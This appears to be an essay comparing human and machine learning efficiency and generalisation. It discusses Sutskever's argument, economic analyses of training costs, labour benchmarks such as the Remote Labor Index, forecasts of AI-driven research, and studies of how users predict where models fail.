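Sutskever argues that people may have a better learning method, and his argument does not depend on the size of the genome. He accepts that evolution may have prepared people very well for seeing and moving, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, a complicated prior is probably not the explanation, and people may simply have "better machine learning, period".

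The argument is about learning rather than skill. When Patel said that models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, Sutskever answered that people are still better at learning both.

One reply is that new subjects can use old abilities. *Discrimination of Small Forms in a Deviant-Detection Paradigm by 10-month-old Infants* reports that people in cultures that do not teach Euclidean geometry still use it intuitively, as do some animals. Some cognitive scientists think that formal geometry grew out of these older systems. Programmers likewise rely on language, planning and keeping track of what changes and what stays the same. This reply works well for geometry and simple arithmetic, but it is harder to say which ancient ability prepares someone for abstract algebra.

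People may also have adapted the subjects themselves to suit human learners. They invented the notation, programming languages and textbooks, and tended to keep the ones that other people could learn. Multiplying 47 by 23 is much easier to teach than multiplying XLVII by XXIII, though the problem is the same. Part of what looks like fast learning may therefore come from generations of work on the material. Language models share some of this benefit because they train on the same textbooks, but nobody chose the notation to suit them.

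Sutskever's argument is persuasive against a prior specifically for mathematics, but a more general prior could help with mathematics without having evolved for it. In an experiment described in the essay that Byrnes answered, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict patterns on a grid before teaching it ordinary text, mathematics or code. Each sequence of patterns followed a different hidden rule and contained no words, but the model then learned up to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. The gain is tiny compared with the ratios in the previous section, but it shows that training in one domain can speed up learning in others that seem unrelated.

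### Telling a better prior from a better method

The distinction between a prior and a better learning method is not perfectly sharp, because every method has some inductive bias. But a prior helps most on tasks that fit it, while a generally better method should help on many kinds of task, including those that do not match people's expectations. Researchers could give people and machines unfamiliar tasks whose rules are equally short to describe but differ in how natural they seem to people. If the human advantage disappeared on the unnatural tasks, the prior would be the more likely explanation.

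Existing results partly support this. Misleading pictures slowed Dubey's players more than uninformative ones did, as we would expect if the players were relying on prior knowledge. Chollet's point that people are helpless in four dimensions also fits.

Learning speed on a single task is not enough to decide the matter. A prior can raise a learner's starting score without changing its rate of improvement, as on CIFAR-10. It can also make learning much faster by excluding most of the possible rules, as it did for EMPA.

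EMPA and DDQN differed in both prior knowledge and learning method, so comparing them cannot show how much each contributed. A more direct test would vary each factor while holding the other fixed. Removing EMPA's planned exploration was a step towards such a test.

For mathematics, experimenters could invent two formal systems with equally short rules, one that resembles moving objects around and one that resembles nothing people know. Sutskever's explanation predicts that people would learn both much faster than a machine with no preparation for either. If people were quick only with the first, what they already knew would better explain their advantage.

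## What the comparison is used to argue

Sutskever's argument about mathematics and programming is part of a broader claim, which he made to Patel in November 2025, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Other writers start from the same comparison and reach very different conclusions about how soon AI will match people and whether the gap matters.

### One word for several abilities

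Sutskever was trying to explain why models did so well on hard tests but had so little economic effect. His example was a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

Sutskever described two students who practise competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find and then generate more.

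Sutskever uses "generalisation" for several abilities in the example and the analogy. Avoiding the returning bug takes reliability on a familiar kind of task. Reaching a high standard in 100 hours takes sample efficiency, and a good career takes transfer from contest problems to other work. Patel added ease of teaching, since a junior researcher can pick up a mentor's way of thinking from conversation, without a score for every attempt. A learner can be strong in one of these and weak in another. A model that learns a new programming library from one reading of the manual may still make careless mistakes with it.

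The analogy also compares two students of different talent. It gives a good reason to discount a high score that follows heavy preparation, but it doesn't show that the extra 9,900 hours harmed the first student.

A gap between a model's test scores and its usefulness does not have to come from poor generalisation, because it also depends partly on what developers chose to train the model on. Sutskever suspects that developers take ideas from public tests when they make that choice. If two models generalise equally well but only one was trained on test-like problems, that model's score will exaggerate its usefulness more.

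### Is human-level AI far off?

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that human-level AI is not near, because nobody knows how to close the gap in sample efficiency. This argument assumes that AI must learn as efficiently as people do to reach human level, and that researchers will not find out how to achieve this soon. The second assumption does not follow from the fact that they don't know how now.

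Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) disputes the second premise by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but a single learning algorithm, AlphaZero, mastered both games. AI systems that were good at AI research might therefore develop a more efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre, and that algorithm would probably work on real jobs too. Forethought expects these systems to learn less efficiently than people at first, which would slow them down because there would be no tutorials or years of other people's code to train on when they invented a technique. The argument depends on inefficient learners being able to do enough original research to find the better algorithm.

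### Is a better algorithm waiting to be found?

Byrnes agrees with Bouchard that current methods lack something fundamental, but he emphasises that a much better algorithm must exist, since the brain uses one. The two views are compatible, because an algorithm can go undiscovered for decades.

Fast human learning is evidence for a better algorithm only if the advantage comes from how the brain learns, rather than from its size or from what people inherit. Sutskever takes people as proof that better learning is possible, but he allows that a nerve cell may do more computing than researchers think, in which case matching the brain could take much more hardware.

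Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need only about one gaming graphics card, even for training. He bases this mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, so a smaller gap in sample efficiency would not refute it.

### Is the gap an artefact?

The 2026 essay that Byrnes answered argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, such as one between an experienced adult and an untrained network. It attributes the rest to missing components that researchers roughly know how to build, including a learned model of the world in which a system can plan and practise. According to the essay, these components will probably need more computation.

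The essay is persuasive about many individual comparisons, but it explains them in different ways, using network size for self-driving cars, prior knowledge for video games and the senses for language. The conclusion that familiar means can close the whole gap also depends on the missing components working together in one system outside simple games, which nobody has shown yet. The essay estimates a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, could learn to drive as well as a person.

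### Does the gap matter economically?

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026, Patel argues that the gap is real but may matter little for much office work. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer. A company can afford to train a model this way because it can use that model in billions of sessions.

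If teaching a skill costs F, the model uses it N times, and each use costs c to run, then

average cost per use = F / N + c.

Suppose the training costs $50 million. Over 100 million uses, that adds 50 cents per use. If the task comes up only 5,000 times before it changes, the training adds $10,000 per use, and a person who can learn the job in a week is probably cheaper.

The argument therefore works only for tasks that are common and stable enough to train for in advance. Patel accepts that jobs differ in this respect, and says that software engineering often involves unfamiliar problems. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026, because AI makes their work more valuable.

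The essay that attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons agrees with Patel on the economics. Its author thinks rapid automation could happen even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people. People would keep an advantage in work where new situations arise faster than developers can train models for them, if automating that work also cost more than the wages it saved.

### What children do

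The psychologist Alison Gopnik is more concerned with where a learner's knowledge comes from than with how much data it needs. The John Templeton Foundation reports that she prefers to compare AI to the folk tale of stone soup, in which a traveller boils a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. For a language model, the ingredients are what people have written. The foundation says she rejects the comparison of AI to the golem, a clay creature that comes to life and escapes control.

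Children also learn by imitation, but Gopnik points out that imitation would be useless if nobody ever discovered anything new. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes an online experiment in which Gopnik's team compared AI models with four-year-olds. The children saw on-screen machines that lit up when certain combinations of virtual blocks were on them. They could not have learned how these machines worked by reading about other machines.

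Leading models have since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 by trying things, so learning from one's own experiments no longer separates children from machines. They have also gone beyond what people had written. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports that AI produced hundreds of important new mathematical results and solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours.

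Unlike AI systems, children still choose much of what they investigate. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields of mathematics. Gopnik's argument now applies better to choosing questions than to answering them.

### Evidence from real work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

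A sixteenfold rise in 13 months counts against the expectation that weak generalisation would keep AI out of paid work. But the index does not record how a model became good at a project, so the rise could come from better learning, more training on similar work, or both. If it came mostly from training on similar work, it supports Patel's economic argument and leaves the gap in sample efficiency unchanged. Astra did very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 yet failed on about four in five freelance projects, so learning a small game quickly is evidently not enough to produce work that a client would accept.

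*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (April 2026) asked workers to evaluate AI output on text-based tasks from the labour market and found success rates mostly between 44 and 67 per cent. It projects that, if recent progress continues, AI will do most such tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030. These rates are much higher than those on the *Remote Labor Index*, perhaps because "minimally sufficient" is a lower standard than matching a professional.

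Progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found something similar, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

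These results support Sutskever's claim about transfer. Reinforcement learning gives models most of their practice on problems with checkable answers, and their skill has not fully carried over to problems that require judgement. But the human experts had spent years practising judgement, and people's skills often transfer poorly too. A fair test of transfer would compare the models with people who had also practised only on problems with checkable answers.

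METR is also known for measuring the length of tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from this measure with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. This is the same kind of gap between tests and usefulness that puzzled Sutskever a year earlier, though models had improved enormously in between.

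### Patel's change of forecast

On 13 November 2026, Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

Patel (2026) still thinks models generalise poorly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel calls them worse than people at almost everything, and notes that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot work as Patel's video editor. In the new forecast, Patel assumes that a narrow ability is enough to start with, because AI that becomes very good at AI research can help find whatever the models lack. Like Forethought, Patel therefore rejects the inference that a large gap between models and people will take a long time to close.

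The success in mathematics persuaded Patel because AI research seems even better suited to such systems. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants a method that measurably improves its models, whether or not anyone understands why it works.

Cindy Wu objected that choosing a measure that a system cannot game is most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as loss on text held back from training and how quickly a system masters a new video game. This answers only part of the objection. A lower loss is easy to verify, but the rejected papers suggest that AI agents still struggle to decide which research is worth doing.

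Informed people still disagree about the timing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by 2027.

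### What a human yardstick is for

Some of these writers disagree partly because they compare machines with people for different purposes, and a comparison that is unfair for one purpose may be right for another.

Sutskever cites people as proof that better learning is possible. One fast learner is enough to support that claim, however well the average person learns. But the example doesn't show when engineers could build a machine to match that learner.

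To forecast whether AI will replace workers, we should compare it with the worker an employer would otherwise hire, at the price the employer would pay. The trillions of tokens used to train the model matter only through their effect on its cost. The *Remote Labor Index* suits this purpose fairly well, but it uses freelance projects, which are more self-contained than most jobs. Arvind Narayanan, one of the three people who described the chasm, argues in a note on AI research that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would then do the work between those tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. If Narayanan is right, AI could complete every listed task in a job without replacing the worker.

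A scientific model of the mind has to reproduce people's mistakes as well as their correct answers. Lake and Baroni trained their network to reproduce the errors that participants made in an invented language. Without those errors, the network would translate the language more accurately but would be a worse model of the participants.

A machine can generalise well and still fail in the ways people do. Any preference that helps a learner with common cases will mislead it in some others, as when a person keeps using a simple rule after it has stopped working. A machine with the same preference would fail in the same cases. A machine that generalises well can also outperform people, as some networks did on distorted photographs. Copying people more closely can even make a machine worse. Ilievski and colleagues give stereotyping as an example of human overgeneralisation, and teaching a hiring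 program to stereotype would not improve it.

### What users expect a model to do next

People who use a model also need to predict where it will fail. Suppose one model gets 95 per cent of an accountant's questions right, with errors scattered at random, and another gets 90 per cent right but fails only on foreign tax. The accountant can trust the second model on everything except foreign tax, but has to check every answer from the first. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that a model with high average accuracy can be hard to use if people can't tell where it is reliable.

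Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these predictions. An ordinary test uses a fixed set of questions, but users choose their questions partly according to what they think a model can do. A model's performance in use is therefore

Σ h(x given f) · t(x, f(x)),

where h is how often people give question x to model f, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model can score lower on this measure. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic, and users realise this. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. If users trust it with all three equally, a third of its answers are wrong, while the weaker model makes no mistakes on the questions it receives.

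Vafa and colleagues measured people's real expectations by asking them online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed how the model had answered a different question and let people revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to change it. A wrong answer tended to change people's expectations more often than a right one.

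Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict these judgements, then compared the predicted expectations with what eight models got right. The table shows three of the eight models. A higher score means expectations matched results better. The first column of scores is for a user who relies on a model when its chance of being right seems at least 50 per cent, and the second is for a user who requires 99 per cent.

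| Model | User requires 50% | User requires 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7 billion parameters) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models for the relaxed user and the worst for the cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. For example, people who saw Llama-2 solve an economics problem became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong.

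The result for cautious users is weaker than the ranking suggests. The eight scores differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99 per cent level, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model gets wrong, but it does not improve when the model gets fewer wrong. GPT-4 could therefore have the lowest score and still do the least harm. The more robust finding is that people would have given every model roughly a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions it got wrong. The models are now several generations old, and users' expectations may have changed.

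People also err by trusting algorithms too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites experiments from 2015 in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after watching it work, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster.

Researchers disagree about whether machines have to think like people to become predictable. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes our poor predictions of model behaviour to abilities that models lack, such as noticing that one is doing badly and changing course. One remedy it suggests is to reproduce the mental processes behind human behaviour. Ilievski and colleagues think it is enough for people and machines to arrive at matching concepts, even by different processes. They also want machines to give reasons that a person can check.

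Their case for this kind of alignment is that it would help people and machines work together. Statistical systems can handle large amounts of complicated data and people can supply common sense, so a team should be able to beat either alone. But Ilievski and colleagues cite evidence that in many domains, teams still do worse than the better of the two partners. A team gains from different strengths only if its members know whose answer to trust in each case, and a person who expects a machine to generalise like a human colleague will sometimes trust the wrong answer.
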